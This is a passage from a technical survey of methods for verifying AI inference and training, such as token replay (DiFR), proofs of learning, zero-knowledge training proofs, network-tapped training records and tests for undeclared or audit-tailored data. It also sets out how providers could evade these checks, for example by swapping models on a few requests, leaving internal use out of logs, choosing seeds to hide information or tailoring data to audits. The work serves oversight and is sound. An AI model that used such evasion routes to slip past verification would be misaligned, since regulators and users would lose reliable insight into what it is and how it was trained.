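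In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. DiFR could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the reference model using 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

Smaller changes took more text to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test reliably detected 4-bit weights, lower precision in the model's working memory, a wrong seed, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the temperature change was harder to detect because honest runs on two types of Nvidia chip already differed noticeably. Results improved when the provider and verifier used the same type of chip. Accepting more kinds of hardware therefore makes the test less sensitive.

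These figures apply to a provider that alters all its responses in the same way. If only 1% of responses come from another model, the verifier has to judge each sampled response separately. With 459 responses and a 1% false alarm rate per response, the verifier would expect four or five false alarms from an honest provider. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the rate per response would have to be about 1 in 46,000. The verifier could instead start with a looser threshold and recheck the flagged responses with a bit-exact replay.

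A provider that chooses the seed after seeing the prompt can influence the answer while still running the committed model. If the user or the verifier supplies the seed instead, the provider loses most of this freedom and has less room to hide information in the outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of activations, the intermediate values inside the model. The provider compresses them with a random projection and sends the result with the answer. This version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, with the same AUC. An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own tests it detected changes of model, prompt and precision without error, but Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold failed to detect small deviations such as quantisation.

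Activation fingerprints show that the committed model produces these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues call the first a proof of "reconstructability" and distinguish it from evidence about how the provider generated the text. DiFR's token test is stronger on this second point because it also checks how the provider's software chose each token.

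### Tests that use only the answers

Customers can look for a swapped model without any help from the provider if they have a trusted copy to compare it with. Model Equality Testing, which Karvonen and colleagues review, collects answers to the same prompts from both and computes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the provider, and E stands for the average. The function k measures how similar two texts are, for example by counting the positions at which they agree. If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources are on average as similar as two answers from the same source, so the result is close to zero.

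The rank-based uniformity test takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt. It ranks the provider's answer against the others by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of low or high ranks suggests a different model.

Both tests compare distributions, so they can show that a provider's answers as a whole look wrong, but not that a particular answer came from the committed model. They also lose power quickly when substitution is rare. If a fraction ε of the answers comes from another model, the MMD shrinks in proportion to ε, and the number of answers needed to detect the substitution grows roughly with 1/ε². Catching a provider that swaps the model for 1% of requests therefore takes about 10,000 times as many answers as catching one that swaps it for all of them.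 With replay, the number of checks grows only with 1/ε, so catching the same provider takes about 100 times as many checks. The tests can also miss a substitute that behaves differently only on rare prompts if the auditor never sends such prompts.

Because the tests need a trusted copy, the public can apply them only to openly published models. For these models, users can apply DiFR without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise from the formula. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. For closed models, a regulator would need its own access to the committed weights.

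### Responses that never reach the verifier

A proof of inference covers only the answer that comes with it. Song notes that it shows that the provider holds a valid trace, but not which chips computed it. Nor does a valid proof show how much computing the provider did, because a provider can pass such proofs cheaply, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

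Sampling from a log has the same weakness as sampling from an inventory, because the verifier can pick only responses that the provider entered. Users of public services can help find omissions. A user who has kept a copy of a response, which the provider cannot alter, can ask the provider to open the matching log entry. If the provider can't, the log is incomplete.

When a company uses a model internally, nobody outside has such a copy. Employees may use the model to write code, or automated agents may run experiments with it. If the company keeps that work out of the log, the verifier can replay every entry and find no discrepancy, even though an undeclared model is running on the same chips.

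## Tying the weights to a declared training run

Proofs of inference and replays can show that answers come from the committed weights, but not how the developer produced those weights. Many rules depend on facts about the training itself, such as whether a run stayed below 10²⁵ operations or left out a prohibited dataset. A verifier cannot determine these facts from the finished weights, because they concern months of earlier computing.

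The developer can commit to a log of the run, and training has a structure that makes such a log checkable. It proceeds in small steps. In each step the program measures the model's error on a batch of data, computes how the error would change with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts all the weights slightly:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here Wₜ is the set of weights after step t, Bₜ is the batch, L is the loss, or error, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. Large models use more elaborate update rules, but anyone who has the state before a step and the batch can still recompute the state after it. A run is therefore a chain of T steps, and a verifier can check any of them separately.

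### Rerunning parts of a recorded run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built a protocol on this property in *Proof-of-Learning*. During training, the developer saves the weights from time to time as checkpoints and records which data it used in each step. The verifier later picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, reruns the steps between them and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Apart from the record-keeping, the training does not change.

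The protocol was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model that someone may have stolen, and over whether a contractor's machine did its share of a training job. A thief has the finished weights but no record of the training that produced them. Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards from the finished weights takes at least as much computing as training did, so forging a record would save the thief no computing. The argument is weaker for a regulator, who usually worries that a developer did more computing than it declared, or different computing. A developer with a large budget may be willing to pay for a false record.

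As with replayed answers, reruns on different chips differ slightly, so the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures the gap between the rerun and the recorded checkpoint relative to how far the weights moved in that segment. If the weights moved by 10 units and the rerun ends 0.1 units from the checkpoint, the error is 1%. Any such tolerance leaves room for false records. According to *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the published attacks on the 2021 protocol exploited its tolerance.

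That paper also found that rerunning 50 of 1,000 epochs (passes through the dataset) took 6.1% of the original training time. Rerunning an epoch is no faster than training it the first time, whereas a verifier can check a model's finished answer several times faster than the model wrote it. In the paper's tests, most kinds of false record failed at whichever stage the verifier checked. The exception was a partly honest record, to which the usual sampling formula applies. If a tenth of the epochs are false, 50 checks miss them all about 0.5% of the time.

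Because reruns take a lot of compute, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* adds tests that need less compute and cover every segment. The verifier looks for outliers in the model's loss on held-out data and for unusual jumps in the weights between checkpoints.

The verifier needs the weights to run any of these tests, and it also needs the data to rerun a segment. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues considered two ways to keep both secret without proofs. The first is to have a third party do the checking, but the two sides rarely trust the same one. The second is multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly on data that none of them can see. By a rough calculation, training even an eight-layer image network this way could require up to 5 petabytes of network traffic.

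### Proving each step in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check a training run without repeating it. The trainer proves that each new set of weights follows from the previous one and the committed data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this substantially harder than proving inference because training takes a long time, often involves randomness and carries state from one step to the next.

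In ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' auditing system, the trainer first commits to every training example. A public source of randomness then sets the order of the examples, because a trainer that chose the order could use it to steer the result. The trainer starts from random weights or a public pre-trained model and proves that it correctly computed each batch's forward pass (the answers), backward pass (the gradient) and weight update. At the end, it commits to the finished weights.

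Like Solberg's proofs of inference, these proofs use whole numbers, and training is especially sensitive to rounding because each update is small. Rounding every division down lowered image classifiers' scores on a standard test by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points. With rounding to the nearest value, models trained on three image datasets scored within 0.7 points of ordinarily trained ones. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated, from a full training run and the price of individual proofs, that the cheapest configuration that stayed within one point would have cost $282 to prove. The system keeps the weights secret but reveals the architecture.

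*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system whose proofs do not grow with the length of the run. After each step, the trainer proves that it carried out the step correctly and that a valid proof exists for everything before it, so the latest proof covers the whole run. For an image network with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images, the proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check.

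Producing the proof took 22 minutes per step, though a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* gives 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) for the same network. Even at the faster speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. The network is also about 40,000 times smaller than the largest version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, is easier to prove because it need not change most of the weights. In a common method called LoRA, the trainer freezes each large weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices A and B, so that the model uses W + AB. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a typical width of 16, the trainer learns about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

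Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that VeriLoRA, a proof system for this method, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a short run of 1,000 steps on one chip would take between one and three days.

In the paper's own measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 or 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the commitments to the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Memory was a harder limit than speed for larger models. A step with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens did not fit on a 40-gigabyte chip and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

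*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but these figures are hard to compare because Xia and colleagues could find no model size for them.

| System | What the trainer proves | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 47–328 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step on 16 images | 10 million | 15–22 min |
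| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Loss of the finished model on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The same | 13 billion | 131 s |

A proof of fine-tuning takes the base model as given. Unless someone has also verified how the developer trained that model, only the last and usually smallest part of the training has been verified.

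### Proofs about the finished model

Some researchers prove a property of the final weights instead of proving each training step. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) do this for a reason besides saving computation. A trainer that picks its own random seed can bias a model while following the training algorithm exactly, and a proof that it followed the algorithm would still be valid. Tan and colleagues therefore prove that the final weights are close to the mathematically best ones.

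Their method works for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl curves upwards by at least μ everywhere, the gradient at the finished weights W limits their distance from the best weights W*:

‖W − W*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(W)‖ / μ

A single gradient is enough for this bound, however many steps the training took. The guarantee does not apply to large language models, because their loss does not have the required shape.

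*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, uses the model's loss as the property to be proved. The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range. The trainer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer proves the loss of the committed weights on these texts. The auditor can also ask for the loss on a particular document, where an unusually low value suggests that the model memorised it.

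Committing to a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights took 138 to 206 seconds, and the trainer can reuse that commitment in later audits. Proving took only 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times larger. But these times cover only the model's main operations, not a complete proof. The researchers measured the operations on synthetic inputs, estimated some from fitted curves, and added up the times.

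A proof of this kind can be used to answer questions about what a model can do, but not to enforce a limit on training. Two models that reach the same loss receive equally good proofs, even if one used ten times as much compute or was trained on a prohibited dataset.

### A record that the trainer cannot write alone

The trainer writes the record, and can still invent a consistent one for a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose tying the record, in five stages, to events outside the trainer's control. They worked out the design for pre-training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text.

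Before training, the trainer publishes the opening hash described earlier, which combines the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights. The architecture entry fully describes one training step, including the number format, the seed that shuffles the data and the order in which the chips add numbers. The verifier sees only the hash of this entry, so the architecture stays secret, unlike in ZkAudit. The trainer can also include promises in the opening hash, such as a maximum number of operations.

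The verifier picks random positions in the committed dataset. The trainer runs one complete training step on the examples at those positions, starting from the committed initial weights, and proves that it ran the step correctly. It could not have prepared this step in advance, because it did not know the positions when it published the hash. The step shows that the committed plan, data and weights are compatible and that the trainer can train with them. It does not show whether the data are genuine or what happens in later steps.

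**Hashing values during the run.** In every step the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each of the model's 126 layers, about 35 gigabytes in all. The trainer publishes the hashes and links them into a chain:

aₜ = H( aₜ₋₁ ‖ Cₜ ‖ hₜ ‖ t )

Cₜ commits to the values and weights of step t, and hₜ is a tag computed from that step's network traffic. As in Perry and Zhukov's warhead records, each link contains the one before it, which prevents the trainer from rewriting earlier steps.

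**Tapping the traffic between machines.** A large model is spread over thousands of chips, which exchange results in every training step. The verifier installs passive network taps on the cables between the machines. The taps hash all the traffic, so part of the record doesn't come from the trainer. They also let the verifier count the training steps and compare that count with the number in the declared chain to detect missing steps. The design also allows network cards that sign their own hashes, which is a weaker option but needs less new equipment.

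Before training starts, the verifier chooses a random seed and publishes a commitment to it. After the run, the verifier signs the last link of the chain, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed. A public function turns the seed into the list of steps, layers and values to check. The trainer cannot confine its violations to unchecked places because it does not know during training which places will be checked. Committing to the seed in advance also prevents the verifier from changing its selection after seeing the record.

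Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate a check with a tiny model on two machines. The first machine multiplies its input by its weights, replaces negative results with zero and sends the outcome to the second. Say the verifier picks a value for which the input is (1, 2) and the weights are (3, −1). The result has to be

1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1.

The trainer proves that these inputs and weights are among those it committed to, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the same value, 1, appears in both its hashed results and the message the tap recorded. If the trainer invented a record, the record would have to match traffic that had already crossed the cable.

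In the real design, each result is a sum of up to tens of thousands of products, and the proof reproduces the chip's floating-point rounding exactly. The fast matrix test with a random vector can't be used because it adds the numbers in a different order and would reject correct results. For most matrices, the trainer instead proves 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of a matrix is wrong, this sample misses the error with probability about 10⁻²⁰ or less. If only 0.01% is wrong, it misses the error 63% of the time.

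The taps cannot record the data that eight chips in one server exchange over internal links. Matching the bytes on a cable to the values in the model is also an unsolved problem, because the standard communication software can arrange the same data differently depending on its settings. Nobody has yet built an open, formally verified tap that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second.

### What the sampled steps catch

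The verifier checks a sample of steps, so its chance of success depends on how many steps are bad. If 1% of them are, 1,000 randomly chosen steps miss them all with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 23,000. If only one step among T is bad, the verifier catches it with a probability of about 1,000/T. In a run of 100,000 steps that is 1%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accordingly describe the scheme as detection-grade and do not claim cryptographic certainty for the run as a whole.

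Exceeding a computing limit takes many training steps or a larger model, and either leaves traces throughout the record. If a trainer used α times as much data as it committed to, Q random checks of the input data find a mismatch with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks give a 99% chance of detecting a trainer that used twice the declared data, and 49 checks give the same chance if it used 10% more. Each step's proof can also include a running total of operations, which must stay below the promised maximum. The researchers estimate that checking a run against a computing limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

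Verification is weakest against violations that fit into a handful of steps. The tests that *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* applies to every segment could help when such a violation causes an unusual jump in the weights or the loss. The alternative is to prove every step, as Kaizen does, which takes much more computation.

Honest trainers will also fail some checks, because chips occasionally make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 of them in a run of this size. If the run has 100,000 steps and each error spoils one, a sample of 1,000 steps would include about one to ten spoiled steps. The verifier therefore needs a rule for how many failures to accept, and a trainer could hide real violations among the accepted failures. The researchers list distinguishing violations from chip errors as one of 13 open problems.

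Storage also limits the checks. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. The trainer could instead keep a few checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, if its software can reproduce those steps bit for bit. Otherwise the verifier would have to choose and check samples during the run, before the trainer deletes the old weights.

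### Estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total overhead at 2 to 10% for a $100 million training run. They have not built the system, and only one item in their budget is based on a measurement of its full cost.

| Part of the design | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software that makes every rerun identical | 1.6–8.2% | Measured for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips |
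| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; a simpler version would add 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs for a mixed sample of checks | about 0.33% | Estimate |

The measured entry rises from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192. It also leaves out a common way of splitting a model, in which the chips in one server share the work on each layer. In benchmarks of traffic between these chips, the settings that gave identical results reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89%. The researchers think custom software could avoid most of this loss.

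The sampled proofs cover less of the training run than the detection figures might suggest. Proving one full step takes about seven hours on 1,024 chips and costs about $14,000. The mixed sample contains only ten such proofs, plus 10,600 narrower checks that each cover a single operation or a few layers. Proving all 1,000 steps in full would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The cheaper mixed sample still finds steps that are wrong throughout, such as those that used undeclared data, but it is much less likely to find an error confined to one layer of a few steps.

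Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 5 × 10⁵, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite as the prevailing figure. At that rate, proofs for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The new design's overhead is 2 to 10%, mostly because it only spot-checks the run. It leaves most steps unproven and checks a sample of the values in the rest. The sampling within a step alone reduces the work from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ elementary constraints to 2.6 × 10¹³. A proof of the complete run would still be far from feasible.

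If there is coordinated progress on the open problems, the researchers expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. The researchers consider the first two increasingly important for the most capable models.

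### Where the initial weights come from

A chain of verified steps shows how the starting weights changed, so its value depends on what those weights were. A trainer could declare a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold, but start it from a model already trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Every step in the record could be correct and every sampled check could succeed, yet the finished model would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and would reflect whatever data the earlier training used.

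The initial weights therefore need an origin that the verifier can check. Jia and colleagues allow either a random draw from a declared distribution or an earlier model with its own valid record. ZkAudit also accepts a public pre-trained model, since everyone can at least agree on what that model is. When training starts from an earlier model with a record, the records form a family tree, in which a fine-tuned model points to its base model and the base model points to a random start.

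A hash of the initial weights doesn't show whether they were random or already trained, since either can be hashed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this part of their design unfinished. A natural solution is to generate the weights from a public seed with a published program, so that a verifier could regenerate them or the trainer could prove that they match. The program's description would have to specify many details, including the distribution for each layer, the number format and the order in which the file stores the weights, because any deviation changes the hash. The seed should come from someone other than the trainer, for the reason Tan and colleagues give.

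### Proofs or plain reruns

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the proof of the backward pass the riskiest item on their list. They write in their overview that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, for a model with a million weights or more. This is wrong as worded, because Kaizen had done so two years earlier for 10 million weights, and ZkAudit for 3.5 million.

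In their detailed description of the problem, they make the narrower claim that nobody has done it for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Kaizen and ZkAudit are consistent with that claim, since both compute with whole numbers and neither handles a language model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that Kaizen also leaves out softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The earlier work makes it unlikely that the backward pass itself is the obstacle, but exact rounding may still be one. The researchers say that a negative result would force them to redesign the protocol.

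Rerunning the sampled steps would avoid this risk. Only the second of the five stages depends on a proof, and an ordinary rerun could replace that proof. A verifier that reran 1,000 of 100,000 steps would use about 1% of the original computing, or $1 million for a $100 million run, compared with $14 million for full proofs of the same steps. The chance of picking a bad step would be the same. A rerun would also compare every value in a step, not just a sample, so it would catch an error in a single layer. Because the design already requires software that gives identical results, the verifier would not need the tolerance that weakened proof-of-learning.

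A rerun needs access to the trainer's secret code, weights and data, and a machine whose result the verifier trusts. The isolated machines proposed for replaying answers inside the developer's facility could also rerun training steps, but a training step needs far more of them. A step of a model with 405 billion weights, for example, does not fit on a single server. With a proof, nothing secret leaves the trainer's machines, and any number of outsiders can check the same proof in milliseconds. They have to trust the proof software instead, and a mistake in it could let false proofs through.

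Reruns are therefore the better choice for an agreement that has to start soon, at least if the two sides can agree on a machine. If the parties later replaced the reruns with proofs, they could keep the same hashes, taps and frozen record.

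## Detecting undeclared or invented training data

A training record can pass every rerun and proof without showing where the dataset came from or whether the developer was allowed to use it. Researchers who design proofs of training usually assume that this problem does not arise. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, explicitly assume that the dataset is authentic and do not consider trainers who forge it or choose it freely.

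A developer can mislead a verifier about training data in three ways. It can train on data it did not declare, such as a prohibited collection of texts on weapons. It can declare data it did not use, such as safety examples it had promised to include. It can also declare exactly the data it used, but make up or select that data so that the model passes an audit. Rerunning training steps can expose undeclared or skipped data, but not data that the developer tailored to an audit.

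### Traces of the data in the weights

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud look for signs that cover the whole training run and take less compute to check. In the task they call Proof-of-Training-Data, a trainer has to convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The trainer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in order of use, the code with its settings and random seeds, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier sees the full transcript and has to keep it secret.

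Their tests use the fact that a model fits text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen. They measure how well a checkpoint W has memorised a text d as

M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out texts) − (loss of W on d).

The verifier computes M at the checkpoints before and after a segment, the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints, and takes the difference:

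ΔM(d) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the loss on a text falls from 3.20 to 3.00 during a segment, while the average loss on held-out texts falls from 3.20 to 3.15. M then rises from 0 to 0.15, which suggests that the text was in the segment's training data. Single texts give noisy results, so the verifier looks at many.

The main experiment used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. The researchers also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the exact order of the training data. On average, a model's memorisation of a text peaked at the checkpoint right after it trained on that text, then faded. The effect was clearer in larger models, and in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, it became weak towards the end of training. Testing 1% of the data was enough to see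 the pattern, and the new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training run.

To make a false transcript harder to construct, the protocol derives the order of the data from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r )

The dᵢ are the items in the dataset, r is a number the trainer picks, and the seed s determines the initial weights and the order of training. Changing one bit of one item gives an unrelated order. The verifier tests whether the checkpoints fit the declared order better than a random one. For a random order, about half of a segment's texts should have a ΔM above the median of the whole dataset. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in a billion.

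Later work has confirmed that the order of training data leaves a trace, even in finished models. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested whether a model gives higher probability to texts from later in a declared training run. They applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the correlation was so strong that chance would produce it no more than about once in 100 million trials. The trace is also specific to one run. Two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights were trained on largely the same text in different orders, and when both were tested against the order used for one of them, only that model showed a correlation.

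This test needs a randomly shuffled dataset and a known order. It can show that a model comes from the declared run, but a model that fits the declared order may also have been trained on other data.

### Declared data that the trainer left out

If a trainer skips part of a segment, the skipped texts behave like held-out ones. The verifier finds the value of ΔM below which, say, 10% of held-out texts fall, and counts how many of the declared texts fall below the same value. The ratio

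λ = (share of declared texts below the value) / (share of held-out texts below the value)

is an estimated upper limit on the skipped fraction.

Suppose that 1% of the texts fall below the value when the trainer has used them all, so λ is 1/10, or 10%. If the trainer skips half of them, the skipped half contributes 5% and the other half 0.5%, for a total of 5.5%. This raises λ to 55%, a little above the 50% actually skipped.

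Choi and colleagues removed 5%, 50% and 95% of the data in a segment, and the estimate separated even the 5% case from honest training. Because λ is only an upper limit, a high value does not prove that the trainer skipped anything, so the verifier has to rerun the segment to check. The test could expose a developer that exaggerates its safety training. It also makes it harder to hide undeclared texts that replace declared ones, because the test could reveal that declared texts are missing.

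### Undeclared data

Memorisation tests do not reveal added data, because the verifier needs a copy of the texts to test for them. It could compute ΔM for a particular collection only if it suspected that collection had been used and had a copy.

Another sign of extra data is that the weights often move further during the segment. Choi and colleagues added data to single segments of the GPT-2 run. The weights moved noticeably further when a segment contained 50% more data from the same source (web pages) or 5% more from a different one (computer code). Rerunning a suspicious segment can then confirm the mismatch.

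That 5%, the smallest undeclared share in the experiments, is about 25 million tokens, or 0.28% of the whole run. In a run on 10 trillion tokens, 0.28% would be 28 billion tokens, enough for a very large prohibited collection. The researchers acknowledge that their tests miss modest additions to a few segments, so the tests cannot yet detect copyright violations or a hidden trigger that a developer plants with a few examples. The tests also do not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist before training starts.

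A verifier without a transcript has even less evidence. Membership inference attacks try to tell from a finished model whether a given text was in its training data. According to *Winter Soldier* (2025), these attacks perform close to chance on large language models and offer no guarantee against false detections. *Obliviate* (2025) reports that a developer can remove memorised passages after training, which may weaken tests based on memorisation. Choi and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after the model saw the text, and pooling the results for many texts.

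*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) compared the memorisation approach with a log of every training step. The memorisation approach could not reliably detect added data, since a model can memorise the declared data normally while also learning from other data. The logging method records a hash of each batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after each step, then replays a random 1% of the steps. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected added, removed and replaced data almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour. For the model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory.

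A verifier can also use the log to check whether a particular text was in the training data. A verifier that has both the data and the model can also check a claim that the trainer withheld a text. The weak point is the program that signs the log, which runs on the trainer's own machine. The program is deliberately scrambled, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter it. A state or a large company could put far more effort into breaking it than a researcher who wants to improve a paper's results, so the method suits scientific publishing better than treaties.

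Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, also found that statistical checks cannot replace replaying training. They trained small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights and compared statistics from each training step with those of a reference run. None of the statistical detectors they tested could distinguish honest runs from invented ones whose records reused genuine statistics. Replaying random segments caught the invented runs at roughly the rate the usual sampling formula predicts. The whole system rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of training the model again, mostly because the verifier trains its own reference model. That requirement would rule out the statistical part for a frontier model, but the replays took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

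The training proof by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues randomly checks input data, which can also reveal undeclared data without any statistics about the model. If a run used ten times as much data as the trainer declared, two of these checks would reveal undeclared data with 99% probability.

Smaller additions take more openings:

| Undeclared data, relative to declared data | Openings for a 99% chance of detection |
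|---|---|
| 900% (ten times the declared total) | 2 |
| 5% | 95 |
| 0.28% | about 1,660 |

The last row corresponds to the smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiments. By this count, a verifier could detect the same share of undeclared data regardless of its source or when the trainer used it during the run, provided the record includes every input. Taps on the network cables help to establish that the record is complete for the declared run, but they don't cover a second run on other chips.

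### Data tailored to the audit

A developer can pass all these checks with a misleading dataset, as long as it declares the dataset and trains on it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied audits in which a provider proves in zero knowledge that its model performs well on an audit dataset. They showed that a provider that knows the audit data in advance can tailor its training data to the audit and train the model by the agreed procedure, and every proof will be valid.

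In one experiment, a certified model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. The main tests used decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on six public datasets. The same approach made models look fair to an auditor even though they treated men and women very differently on other data. Knowing a small part of the audit set was enough to deceive the auditor. Early experiments suggest that the approach also works on neural networks, but the researchers have proved this only for decision trees.

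Comparing the training data with the audit data did not expose the problem. Two standard statistical tests regularly indicated that both came from the same source.

The cryptography works as designed in all of these cases. The problem is that the security definition covers the wrong statement. For a model h and an audit set S with n items, the proof establishes that

(number of errors h makes on S) / n ≤ t,

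where t is the highest error rate that the auditor accepts. The auditor wants to know whether the probability of an error on a *new* item is also below t. The measured rate is a good estimate of that probability only if the choice of S is independent of the model. If the provider saw S before it committed to the model, the two are not independent.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these offer no protection. The other three do not describe their procedures in enough detail to judge, but they allow public audit data, which would make them vulnerable.

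Their remedy changes the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh audit set and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model meets the standard on this set.

This is the same principle as picking chips from an inventory only after the developer has published it. The audit in *zkLLMPoT* already follows this order.

Because any sample is imperfect, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to t + δ, where δ is a safety margin. Luck and colleagues prove that a model with a true error above t + 2δ passes with probability at most

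2·e^(−2nδ²),

and the same bound applies to the chance of rejecting a model with a true error of at most t. With 10,000 audit items and δ = 2%, this comes to about 0.07%. If the auditor requires an error rate of 5%, it accepts measured rates up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving δ to 1% takes four times as many items.

The guarantee holds however the provider made the model, so the auditor does not need to inspect the training data. But it applies only to questions from the same source as the audit set, and real users may ask different ones. Each audit also reveals its questions, so the auditor needs new ones next time. Luck and colleagues suggest that the auditor could instead either keep the questions hidden through joint encrypted computation or audit continuously on users' real requests.

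A fresh test set cannot verify claims about the training data itself, such as claims of differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that a trained model reveals little about any one person in the data. Providers usually achieve it by adding noise during training, and the amount needed depends on how often each person appears. A proof that the provider added the noise correctly is therefore misleading if the same person's record appears several times. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their record with a digital key, so that the provider can prove that every record belongs to a different person. They leave an efficient version of this method, and a proof that it stops other kinds of tailored data, to future work.

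### Signatures and commitments from the data's source

Digital signatures shift some of the responsibility for the data away from the trainer. In the system described in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), each stage of data preparation signs its output before the next stage uses it. A Merkle tree then commits to the finished dataset, and each leaf covers an item's identifier, its label and its file hashes. A public log that nobody can rewrite may store the tree's root. Anyone can then detect a label that changed after the commitment, but not one that was wrong from the start.

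An outside authority can also vouch for the data's content. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs a description of each dataset, including a root hash of its records. A model provider fine-tunes a model on the data and attaches a proof to each answer. The proof shows that the provider holds a valid signature for the dataset, and it links the answer to a committed change in the weights. Users learn that the authority approved the data, but they don't see any patient records. Generating a proof takes less than a second because the provider does not prove the training steps.

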